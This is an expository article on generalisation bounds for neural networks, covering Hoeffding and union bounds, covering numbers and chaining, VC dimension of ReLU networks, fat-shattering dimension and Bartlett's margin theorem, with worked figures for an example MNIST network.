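# Generalisation bounds for large neural networks: covering numbers, fat-shattering dimension and mutual information

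## Background: the generalisation gap, uniform convergence and covers

A generalisation bound guarantees that, with high probability, a trained model's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than a stated amount. The subject goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published a classical result of this kind in 1971. Modern networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, which makes the classical bounds too large to rule anything out.

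A learner receives n examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Each example is an input with its correct label. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1. In classification, the loss is usually 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The *training error* is the average loss over the n examples, the *true error* is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution, and the *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error. A classifier that mislabels 1% of its training images and 4% of new ones has a gap of 0.03. We cannot measure the true error exactly because the distribution is unknown, so a bound must limit it using quantities we can compute.

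Such a guarantee can hold for every distribution, including those in which some inputs hardly ever appear, because inputs that are rare in the sample are also likely to be rare in future data. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, illustrate this with people who rate coffees and never buy one that costs less than a euro. They learn nothing about cheap coffee, but they run little risk of misjudging it because they are unlikely to buy it in the future. The guarantee no longer applies if their habits change, for example if they move to an office that serves only cheap coffee.

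The *hypothesis class* is the set of all functions the learner could output. For a neural network of fixed shape, these are the functions given by every possible setting of the weights. For example, a small network might read images of 784 pixels, pass them through two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and return ten scores, one per category. Each unit has one weight for each of its inputs and one constant, so the network has p = 785,000 + 1,001,000 + 10,010 = 1,796,010 trainable parameters in L = 3 layers of weights. If it trains on the n = 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it has about thirty parameters per image.

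### One function, fixed in advance

Suppose first that someone picks a function before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its true error is the mean of each of them. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

P( |training error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 60,000 images, the chance that the two errors differ by a percentage point or more is at most about 1 in 80,000. By the same inequality, they are within 0.55 percentage points of each other with 95% confidence.

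An ordinary test set works on the same principle. The trained network does not depend on the held-out images, so with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most its test error plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n_test)), where n_test is the number of held-out images. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012. Few proven bounds for networks are nearly as tight, which raises the question of what they are useful for.

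One reason to study generalisation theory is to understand which architectures, algorithms and training sets lead to small gaps. *Basics of generalization theory*, a Princeton lecture chapter, gives this as the theory's purpose, but also notes that an experimenter can do without the theory by holding out data. A held-out guarantee can't explain why a gap is small, because it depends only on the test error and the size of the test set. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, illustrate this with language models that they adapt to judge whether other models' answers are safe. Two adaptations with equal held-out error get the same guarantee, even if one takes a thousand bits to write down and the other a million.

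The other reason is certification when data are scarce. Every example held out for testing is one fewer to learn from, and *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) describes the hope of using all the data both to train a model and to certify it. It is unclear how much this gains. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea with about 30 to 60 examples, where holding any out does real harm to learning. It used PAC-Bayes bounds, whose complexity term measures how far a learned distribution over models has moved from a prior fixed before seeing the data, and tuned both the learners and the bounds to be as tight as possible on simple synthetic tasks. The resulting bounds matched a commonly used test-set bound but were looser than the tightest test-set bound.

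On safety benchmarks of 792 and 1,344 examples, Lamb and colleagues found that certifying on all the data gave guarantees tighter by up to 0.27 and 0.24, respectively, than holding out a very small share. Once they held out around a tenth of the data, the held-out guarantee was tighter. Certification is therefore a reason to use these bounds only for people who cannot spare that tenth, and explaining generalisation seems a stronger reason to study them.

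### A function chosen from the data

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training error of a trained network, because training picks the function after looking at the sample. If 1,024 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is about 63%. Picking out that coin and estimating its chance of heads from its ten tosses gives 100%, when the true chance is 50%. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) gives the simplest repair, which is to bound the difference between training and true error for every function in the class at once, so that the guarantee holds for whichever function training picks.

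For a finite class H with |H| functions this takes one more step. Call a function misleading if its training error lies more than ε from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to 2 exp(−2nε²) for each function. The union bound, an elementary fact of probability, limits the chance that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their separate chances. The probability that H contains any misleading function is therefore at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

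|training error − true error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

For a large class, the term in δ hardly matters, and the gap is at most about √(ln|H| / 2n). Because |H| appears inside a logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Chiang's lecture chapter *Generalization* (2024) considers choosing the best-fitting of 100 randomly initialised, untrained networks. With 60,000 images and 95% confidence, the gap for the chosen network is at most 0.0083, compared with 0.0055 for a single network picked in advance. Choosing from a million candidates would raise the bound only to 0.012.

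*Uniform convergence* means that training and true error are close for every function in the class simultaneously. If the two errors never differ by more than ε, the function with the lowest training error has a true error within 2ε of the best in the class. Its true error is at most ε above its training error, which is no higher than the best function's training error, which is in turn at most ε above that function's true error. Because ε must cover every function, a single function with a low training error and a high true error prevents ε from being smaller than that function's gap, even if training would never find it. Researchers disagree about whether this makes uniform convergence unsuitable for neural networks.

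A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the class of networks it can represent is finite, even though the weights vary continuously in theory. With 32 bits per weight, the example network has at most 2^(32 × 1,796,010) settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 39.8 million *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Dividing by 2n = 120,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 18 on the gap.

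An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 18 on the generalisation gap tells us nothing new. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, counting a bound as vacuous unless it guarantees a lower error than random guessing. With ten equally common categories, the bound would have to be below 0.9.

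Storing each weight in fewer bits lowers the example network's bound, but not to 1. The Princeton chapter suggests rounding the weights to 8-bit integers, if the rounded network still fits the training set almost as well. Rounding brings the bound down to about 9. Even one bit per weight, the minimum, gives 3.2. Getting the bound down to 1 through storage alone would require fitting the whole network into about 173,000 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Keeping 32 bits per weight and adding images instead would take about 20 million images.

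If the chosen function makes no training errors, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) replaces the square root in the finite-class bound with (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n. This works because a function with true error ε makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability at most exp(−εn), which is much smaller than the probability of a moderately misleading average. The improvement is large when the original bound is already small. For 100 functions and 60,000 examples, the new bound is 0.00013. For the example network it is 664, which is worse than the original 18.

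The other refinement, which the useful bounds for language models build on, no longer treats all functions equally. Lotfi and colleagues assign each function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data and replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). The two terms are equal when the prior is uniform. Otherwise, the bound is tighter for functions with high prior probability, such as those with a short description, and looser for the rest.

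### Classes with infinitely many functions

Counting stored parameter settings is crude because a vast number of them behave almost identically. It also fails for classes whose parameters are real numbers. The remedy for both problems is to replace ln|H| with a measure of how many functions in the class differ in a way that matters.

For functions that output one of two labels, one such measure is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, or *shatter*. Petersen and Zech give the example of functions on a line that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Any two points can receive all four labellings, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. For straight cuts through d-dimensional space it is d + 1, which is also the number of parameters. The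 two numbers can differ, though. The functions that output the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a large enough a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of suitably chosen points. When the VC dimension is a finite number k, an infinite class produces at most (en/k)^k different labellings of n > k points, and Zhao's proof applies the union bound to labellings instead of functions. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) gives the result as a gap of at most a constant times √(k/n), and the full statement adds a term for the confidence level. Lamb and colleagues describe bounds of this type as typically vacuous for models with more parameters than data.

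*Rademacher complexity* depends on the actual sample, whereas VC dimension depends on the worst possible one. It measures how well the best-matching function in the class correlates with random plus or minus signs attached to the n training inputs, averaged over many draws of the signs. For functions with outputs of plus or minus 1, it is near 0 if the class has a single member and equals 1 if some member can match every pattern of signs. Bartlett and Mendelson proved that the gap is at most this quantity plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), and that the resulting bound is never much worse than the one from VC dimension and can be much better. Chiang shows that linear functions with a weight vector of length at most B, on inputs of length at most R, have complexity at most BR/√n, whatever the number of weights. This formula is *dimension-free*, though B may well grow with the network in practice. The bound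 is less useful for large networks because they can often fit randomly labelled training data, which pushes the complexity towards its maximum.

A classification network computes real numbers and derives a label from them, and the standard tool for classes of real-valued functions is a *cover*. Here the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs on any input. An ε-cover of a class is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one on the list, so the balls of radius ε centred on the listed functions together contain the class. The *covering number* N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, and the *metric entropy* is its logarithm, ln N(ε).

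In one dimension, a ball of radius 0.1 is an interval of length 0.2. Ten of these laid end to end, with centres at −0.9, −0.7, ..., 0.9, cover the interval from −1 to 1. The covering number is 10 and the metric entropy is ln 10, about 2.3. For the interval from −B to B, Petersen and Zech show that B/ε balls of radius ε, rounded up, are enough.

A cover turns an infinite class into a finite one at the cost of a small error. Suppose that a change of ε in a function's output changes its loss by at most Cε. Replace any function by the nearest one on the list, and its training error and its true error each move by at most Cε. Apply the finite-class bound to the list, and every function in the class has a gap of at most

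√( (ln N(ε) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) + 2Cε

A smaller radius shrinks the last term but lengthens the list. For example, there are infinitely many predictors that multiply an input between 0 and 1 by a single weight w between −1 and 1. If the loss changes no faster than the output (C = 1), then with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.01 needs 100 functions and gives a bound of 0.028, while a radius of 0.001 needs 1,000 and gives 0.011. The argument does not work directly for the loss that is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, because that loss jumps when the output crosses the decision threshold. Theorists avoid this problem by using the *margin*, the distance by which an output clears the threshold on the correct side.

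One can also fix the number of bits and find the smallest radius. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) defines metric entropy this way, as the smallest error achievable with m bits, which are enough to label 2^m balls. On a line from 0 to 1, ten bits can label 1,024 intervals of radius 1/2048, and each further bit halves the radius. In a d-dimensional cube, halving the radius takes d further bits, one for each coordinate. The weights of the example network, if each has a fixed range, fill a cube with 1,796,010 dimensions, so halving the radius takes 1,796,010 further bits.

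## Why covering the weights counts the parameters

Each halving of the radius adds one bit per weight to the example network's metric entropy because of how volume scales in many dimensions. A setting of the weights is a point in p-dimensional space. Stretching a body by a factor r multiplies its volume by r^p, whichever norm measures distance. Comparing volumes therefore shows that the metric entropy of a ball of weights is proportional to p.

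### Counting balls by volume

Take all the weight settings at distance at most R from the origin, and suppose that N balls of radius ε cover them. Each small ball has (ε/R)^p of the volume of the large one. Together they must have at least its whole volume, so

N ≥ (R/ε)^p

This is true of every cover, so a cleverer arrangement of the balls cannot get below it.

For the opposite direction, choose points in the large ball one at a time, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no further point qualifies. Every point of the large ball then lies within ε of a chosen point, because otherwise it would still qualify. Balls of radius ε around the chosen points therefore cover the large ball. To count them, shrink them to radius ε/2. They no longer overlap, since their centres are more than ε apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2. Volume again limits their number:

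N ≤ ((R + ε/2) / (ε/2))^p = (1 + 2R/ε)^p

The metric entropy therefore lies between p ln(R/ε) and p ln(1 + 2R/ε). For the example network, with ε a tenth of R, these bounds are 4.1 and 5.5 million nats. Dividing the smaller one by 2n = 120,000 and taking the square root gives 5.9. Even a very coarse radius helps only a little, because the bounds depend on ε logarithmically. With ε at half of R, the same calculation gives 3.2, the same as for storing one bit per weight.

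### From weights to functions

A bound on the generalisation gap requires a cover of the functions, but so far we have covered only the weights. A cover of the weights also gives a cover of the functions if a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the output. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd, for every input. K is then a *Lipschitz constant* of the map from weights to functions. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rule. If we cover the weights with balls of radius ε/K, any weight setting lies within ε/K of some centre, so its function lies within ε of the function at that centre. The metric entropy of the functions is therefore at most p ln(1 + 2RK/ε).

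The argument now depends on the size of K. We represent the network by L weight matrices A₁, ..., A_L and leave out the constants added at each unit. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is applied between matrices, keeping positive numbers and turning negative ones into zero. The *spectral norm* of a matrix, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, bound K by changing one layer at a time.

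Suppose two networks differ only in layer j, and give both the same input, of length at most 1. The layers before j are identical, so the same vector reaches layer j in both networks. Its length is at most the product of the spectral norms of those earlier layers, because ReLU never lengthens a vector. Layer j then produces two different vectors, which are at most ‖A_j − A′_j‖ times that length apart. Each later layer widens the distance by at most its own spectral norm, and ReLU never widens it. The outputs therefore differ by at most

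‖A₁‖ × ... × ‖A_{j−1}‖ × ‖A_j − A′_j‖ × ‖A_{j+1}‖ × ... × ‖A_L‖

If the two networks differ in every layer, we can swap the layers one at a time and add up the changes. When every spectral norm is at most s, and the distance between two weight settings is the sum of ‖A_j − A′_j‖ over the layers, this gives K = s^(L−1).

K grows exponentially with depth. For 100 layers of norm 2 it is about 6 × 10²⁹, so a bound that contained K itself would be useless. The metric entropy contains only the logarithm of K, (L−1) ln s, which is about 69 in this case. The logarithm turns the product over layers into a factor of roughly L, so the metric entropy is of order pL and the gap is of order √(pL/n), up to logarithms of the norms and the radius. For the example network, √(pL/n) is about 9.5, compared with about 5.5 for √(p/n).

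The factor L can sometimes be avoided. Long and Sedghi start from layers with spectral norm 1 and let training move them by a total distance of at most β. If layer i moves by βᵢ, its norm is at most 1 + βᵢ. The βᵢ sum to at most β, so the product of the norms is at most e^β however many layers there are. For β of at least 5, the generalisation gap is at most a constant times √(p(β + ln λ)/n), plus a term for the confidence level, where λ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the output. This bound has no explicit dependence on depth, but it still grows with the number of parameters p.

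Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, limit each weight separately to between −B and B. For width W (the largest number of units in any layer) and inputs between 0 and 1, they use K = L(W+1)^L B^(L−1). The factor W + 1 appears because each unit sums at most W inputs and a constant. They build the cover by rounding every weight to a multiple of a power of two small enough that the output changes by at most ε.

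For the example network with B = 1, K is 3 × 1,001³, or about 3 billion. Keeping every output within 0.1 requires each weight to be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which takes about 35 bits per weight. The resulting bound on the gap is about 19, slightly worse than the 18 from counting the stored settings at 32 bits per weight. The derivation assumes that every rounding error passes through the network in the most damaging way, which demands more precision than the computer uses. Ou and Bölcskei also show that, for wide and deep networks, the worst case is nearly this bad. For rounded weights to approximate every network in the class, the bits per weight must grow in proportion to L ln W.

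The number of weights means little without a limit on K. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, a 2026 analysis of approximation in bits, gives an example with three parameters, θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number. If the parameters can be any real numbers, this family can approximate every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 to any accuracy.

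### Chaining removes a logarithm

The bound from a single cover has a second term, 2Cε, for the error of replacing each function by its nearest neighbour on the list. For the bound to shrink towards zero as n grows, ε must shrink too, which makes the list longer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* sets the radius to n^(−α) for a chosen α, which adds α ln n nats for every weight. This gives a gap of order √(p ln n / n). *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) presents a bound of the same form. It contains the *Minkowski dimension* of the set of weights, which is the rate at which the set's metric entropy grows with ln(1/ε). For a full ball, this dimension is p.

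The factor ln n is avoidable. With a single cover, the union bound treats the functions on the finest list as unrelated, although many of them are nearly identical. *Chaining*, which goes back to Richard Dudley, uses a sequence of covers whose radii halve each time. It starts from the function on the coarsest list that is nearest to the network, then adds a correction to reach the nearest function on each finer list in turn. At radius ε there are at most N(ε) × N(2ε) possible corrections, each of size at most 3ε.

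Massart's lemma limits how well the best of M candidates can correlate with random signs on n inputs. If no candidate exceeds c in size, the average correlation of the best one is at most c√(2 ln M / n). The fine lists are long, but their corrections are tiny, and the factor c shrinks much faster than √(ln M) grows. Adding up the steps gives an integral. In the version that Jiao and colleagues state, for a class that contains the zero function and whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most

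4δ + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from δ to 1

for any δ between 0 and 1. For a network with weights between −1 and 1, ln N(ε) is about p ln(K/ε). The integral of √(ln(1/ε)) from 0 to 1 is finite, about 0.89, so δ can go to zero and the radius no longer depends on n. The complexity is at most 12√(p(ln K + 1)/n). The factor p multiplies the metric entropy at every radius, so it comes out of the integral as √p, and chaining cannot reduce it.

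Long and Sedghi warn that applying Dudley's integral in the standard way makes the dependence on K exponentially worse, so they use a 2001 result by Evarist Giné and Armelle Guillou instead. Stopping the integral at the largest possible output, as above, also keeps K inside the logarithm.

Chaining saves little for the example network. A single cover of radius 1/√n needs about 27.3 nats per weight, of which 21.8 come from K and 5.5 from the radius. Chaining removes only the 5.5, and its constant of 12 more than cancels that saving. The resulting bound on the complexity is about 310, although the complexity cannot exceed 1. Chaining makes the bound fall faster as n grows, but at 60,000 images the single cover gives a smaller bound.

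### Many weight settings, one function

The lower limit (R/ε)^p applies to weight settings but does not carry over to functions, because different settings can compute the same function, and a cover of the weights counts that function many times. If the duplication were large enough, the growth with p would result only from covering weights instead of functions.

Duplicates arise in two obvious ways. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged, and a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings. Doubling all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) uses the reorderings to divide the covering number by about the product of the factorials of the layer widths. *Sharp Covering-Number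 Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) also uses the rescalings. Each hidden unit can be rescaled by one free factor, so removing these duplicates lowers the exponent from p to p − H, where H is the number of hidden units.

These corrections can matter for small networks. Deng and colleagues consider a single hidden layer of 128 units. Reordering divides the bound on the covering number by about 4 × 10²¹⁵, and rescaling at a radius of 0.01 divides it by a further 10²⁵⁶. If the input is a single number, rescaling removes nearly a third of the exponent. Both reductions are minor in wide networks, since a unit with a thousand incoming weights has only one free scale. The example network has H = 2,000 hidden units and 1,796,010 parameters. Together the two corrections remove about 60,000 of 43 million nats, which lowers the generalisation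 bound from 19.00 to 18.99.

There are other duplicates, since a unit that never switches on, for instance, can have any outgoing weights. But Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth transformations of the whole weight space that leave every function unchanged. They also prove a lower bound on the number of balls needed to cover the functions themselves, with the same exponent, p − H, for any fixed ReLU network with at least two units in each hidden layer. The growth with the parameter count as the radius shrinks is therefore a property of the functions, not a result of counting duplicate weights.

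How much this says about a practical radius is less clear, because the lower bound contains an unspecified constant that depends on the architecture. Ou and Bölcskei do track their constants. They construct functions on a line with about W²L corners, show that a ReLU network of width W and depth L can compute them, and count how many lie more than 2ε apart. No ball of radius ε can contain two of these, so every cover has at least that many balls. The metric entropy then lies between two multiples of

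W²L log₂((W+1)^L B^L / ε)

where W²L is roughly p. The upper multiple is 30, and the lower one is about one in 92 million. For a network with W = 1,000, L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the metric entropy lies somewhere between 390 bits and about a trillion. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants for convenience and note that improvements are possible. Still, what they have proved is how the entropy grows. It leaves room for the class to be much smaller, at a coarse radius, than the count of weights suggests.

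### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

For classification, the VC dimension gives a sharper test that needs no radius and no limit on the weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters and L layers lies between c·pL ln(p/L) and C·pL ln p, for universal constants c and C, once the network is large and deep enough. The covering argument also produced the product pL, through the logarithm of K, but these bounds are derived separately.

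The lower bound uses a construction called bit extraction. It starts with a table of n rows and m columns that has an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, in each cell. The network must return the label for any row and column, which amounts to shattering nm points. One weight per row stores that row's labels as binary digits. The first layer selects the weight for the requested row, and the following layers extract its digits until they reach the requested column. A deeper network can decode more digits, so the number of labels that one weight can hold grows with depth. Bartlett and colleagues extract several digits at a time, which gives the logarithmic factor. Networks whose units can output only a fixed set of values have a VC dimension of order p ln p, with no factor of L.

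Their upper bound has explicit constants and counts parameters near the input more heavily. For the example network, cut down to a single output, it limits the VC dimension to about 82 million. Storing each weight in 32 bits lowers the limit to about 57 million, because a class of 2^k functions cannot shatter more than k points. Both figures are around a thousand times the number of training images.

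In the worst case, a class with a large VC dimension needs many examples to learn. Suppose that a class shatters k points, that inputs are drawn uniformly from these points, and that a fair coin has fixed the label of each one. Some function in the class then fits every label. A learner with k/2 examples has seen at most half of the points and can only guess on the rest, so its expected error is at least a quarter. Every learning algorithm therefore has some labelling, which may depend on the algorithm, on which it needs a number of examples proportional to k. Bit extraction gives networks whose VC dimension is of order pL ln(p/L), so any bound that holds for every network of a given size, every distribution and every algorithm must grow at least at that rate.

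However, the worst case is a table of random labels, and photographs of handwritten digits do not resemble one. The argument does not settle whether a bound can avoid depending on the parameter count by assuming something about the weights, the data or the training algorithm.

### Where counting parameters works

The best argument for these bounds is that they assume little. They hold for any data distribution and any training method, including one that searches for the worst network in the class. Because the cover controls the output on every input at once, the same count also applies when someone perturbs the inputs on purpose. Deng and colleagues use this to extend the bounds to adversarial training, where the loss is the largest one within a small distance of each example.

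When n far exceeds p, the bounds are also close to the best possible. Deng and colleagues consider a network of known shape whose outputs have Gaussian noise of variance ς². As n grows, the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least of order ς²(p − H)/n. Ordinary least squares achieves this up to a constant and a factor of ln n. The squared error falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate of the general gap, because the noise in comparing two functions shrinks as they get closer together.

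Statisticians can keep p below n by choosing the size of the network. Suppose that p weights can approximate an unknown function to within 1/p, and that estimating them adds a squared error of about p/n. The total, 1/p² + p/n, is smallest at p = (2n)^(1/3), which is about 50 weights for 60,000 examples. In this setting parameter counting gives nearly optimal rates, and Ou and Bölcskei use their covers to remove the last logarithmic factors for functions of bounded slope. The example network has 1.8 million weights for the same 60,000 examples. It would need about 2 billion images to bring its bound from a single cover down to about 0.1.

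A bound that counts weights is also smaller for architectures that share them. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across an image. With 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out, it has 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the image, so Long and Sedghi's bound does not depend on the number of pixels. A fully connected layer between the same two feature maps would have over 4 billion weights for a 32 × 32 image. Long and Sedghi also compare their bound with an earlier one based on the norms of the layers, for a network that starts as the identity and has a small constant added to every weight. The norm-based bound grows exponentially with depth for this network, while theirs grows linearly.

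*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses such covers to bound the error in recovering an expert's reward from a record of the expert's actions. The method first estimates the expert's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and then infers a reward from it. The error bound contains the covering number of the class of policies, and the paper applies it to sparse ReLU networks, where most weights are zero. A cover of sparse networks only has to specify the nonzero weights and their positions, so the number of nonzero weights replaces p, with an extra logarithmic factor.

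Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse language models that score their own answers and train on the scores. They bound the probability that the final model is unsure of its own preferred answer. For a finite class of models the bound contains the logarithm of the number of models. For a simplified language model with d adjustable weights, they replace that logarithm by the metric entropy of a d-dimensional ball, and the bound becomes proportional to

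(d ln(nB/(dρ)))^(3/2) / √n

where B is the radius of the ball and ρ the permitted chance of failure. With d = 4,096, a million examples per round, B = 1 and ρ = 0.05, this expression is about 6,500, before the remaining factors, as a bound on a probability. Fu and colleagues call the dependence on d overly conservative for modern models. They remove it by assuming that the variance of the model's features falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so that only about ln n directions matter. The factor d then becomes ln n, in exchange for an assumption about the data that the covering argument did not need.

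## Fat-shattering dimension: measuring a class at the scale of its margin

A bound can avoid depending on the parameter count by assuming something about the data, or by ignoring differences between functions that are too small to matter. The VC dimension depends only on the sign of a network's output, so outputs of 0.000001 and −0.000001 for two images count as different labels, just as 1 and −1 would. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), pointed out that training usually pushes outputs well away from the threshold between labels. He therefore measured the complexity of the class only at the scale at which the trained network separates its examples.

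### Margins and γ-shattering

The two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the predicted label is the sign of a real output h(x). The margin on an example is y × h(x), which is negative if the prediction is wrong. An output of 0.8 has margin 0.8 if the label is +1 and −0.8 if it is −1.

A class of functions *γ-shatters* the points x₁, ..., x_d if there are levels r₁, ..., r_d such that, for each of the 2^d ways of marking the points high or low, some function h in the class has h(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at every point marked high and h(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at every point marked low. The same levels must work for every marking. The *fat-shattering dimension* fat(γ) is the largest number of points that the class γ-shatters. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced it to learning theory in the early 1990s. The dimension never increases as γ grows, because a wider gap is harder to achieve.

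For example, take two nearly identical points in the plane, x₁ = (0.9, 0.01) and x₂ = (0.9, −0.01), and the linear functions w·x whose weight vector w has length at most 1. Four weight vectors produce all four labellings:

| Labels | Weights w | Output at x₁ | Output at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| − − | (−1, 0) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| + − | (0, 1) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| − + | (0, −1) | −0.01 | 0.01 |

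The class shatters these points in the VC sense, but it does not 0.1-shatter them. The two outputs differ by 0.02 times the second weight, which is at most 0.02 in either direction, so no choice of levels gives both mixed labellings a γ above 0.01. The same class γ-shatters the perpendicular points (1, 0) and (0, 1) for every γ up to about 0.71.

The levels matter because functions can vary a lot without crossing zero. If a class's outputs can vary freely between 0.6 and 0.8 at every point, their sign never changes, but a function's average on a sample can still be far from its true average. In *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues also studied a version with one level for all points. For outputs between 0 and 1, the dimension with separate levels at scale γ is at most about 1/γ times the single-level dimension at scale γ/2.

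The fat-shattering dimension can depend strongly on the scale. For example, the class of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x) shatters any number of points if arbitrarily small differences count. At scale γ, it can only shatter points where e^(−x) is at least 2γ, so fat(γ) is ln(1/(2γ)), rounded down. This is 3 for γ = 0.01 and 13 for γ = 0.000001.

Some classes have infinite fat-shattering dimension even at large scales. The functions sin(ax) have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. At any number of suitably chosen points, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of +1s and −1s, so fat(γ) is infinite for every γ below 1.

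### Bartlett's margin theorem

Fix a scale γ between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ below 1/2 before seeing the data. Bartlett proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every function in the class satisfies

true error < (share of training points with margin below γ) + √( (2/n) × (d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)) )

where d = fat(γ/16). The share includes every misclassified point, since its margin is negative, and every point that the function classifies correctly by less than γ. Call the square root the complexity term. The number of weights enters it only through d, and some classes have infinite VC dimension but finite d. Bartlett's example is two-layer networks with any number of units but a limit on the size of the weights.

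A larger γ makes the complexity term smaller but increases the share of training points with margin below γ. Choosing γ in advance is awkward because the best value depends on the data, but Bartlett notes that a longer version of the paper has a bound that holds for all values at once. Training to a low squared error already limits the share of points with small margins. A point whose margin is below α has an output more than 1 − α away from its label, so it contributes more than (1 − α)² to the total squared error. If the average squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of the training points can have a margin below 0.5, and at most 5% a margin below 0.1.

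The theorem is consistent with the previous section's worst case, a table of random labels. A class with a small fat-shattering dimension cannot fit many random labels with a large margin, so on such data the margin share is large and so is the bound, as it should be. Bartlett compares the theorem with the VC bound, whose complexity term is essentially the best possible when the learner and the error estimate use only the number of misclassified points. The margin theorem improves on the VC bound by also using each output's distance from zero.

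### The proof in four steps

The proof starts by clipping every output to the range from −γ to γ, so differences among outputs above γ, or among those below −γ, no longer matter. If a point has margin at least γ, its clipped output is exactly yγ. If the function misclassifies the point, the clipped output is on the wrong side of zero and so at least γ away from yγ. It is therefore enough to compare how often clipped outputs miss yγ on the training set with how often they miss it by at least γ on new data.

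The next step, symmetrisation, replaces the unknown distribution with a second sample of n examples. If a function's true error is well above the fraction of training examples on which it has a low margin, it will probably make many mistakes on the new examples. So it is enough to show that it is unlikely that any function makes many more mistakes on one half of the 2n examples than it has low-margin points in the other half. All the examples come from the same distribution, so we can pair them up across the two halves and toss a coin to decide whether to swap each pair. Once we fix the 2n points, only the coin tosses are random, and only each function's values at those points matter.

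The class may still be infinite, so the third step covers it. The distance between two functions is now the largest difference between their clipped outputs on the 2n points, whereas the covers in the previous section had to control the output on every possible input. Choose a list of functions so that each clipped function h is at a distance below γ/2 from some g on the list. Then y × g(x) is above γ/2 wherever h has margin at least γ, and below γ/2 wherever h makes a mistake. So if h has many more mistakes in one half than low-margin points in the other, the number of points where y × g(x) is below γ/2 differs between the halves by at least as much. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this for one function g, and the union bound extends the limit to the whole list. If the list needs N functions, the complexity term is √((2/n) ln(2N/δ)).

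We still have to bound N by the fat-shattering dimension, using a combinatorial lemma by Alon, Ben-David and colleagues. We round the clipped outputs to b levels and take a family of functions in which any two differ by at least two levels at some point. We split the family into pairs and, for each pair, pick a point where the two functions differ by at least two levels. There are only 2n points and fewer than b²/2 pairs of values, so many pairs of functions must share both the point and the two values. Among these pairs, the functions with the higher value at that point form one group and those with the lower value form another. Each group contains at least 1/(2nb²) of the original family.

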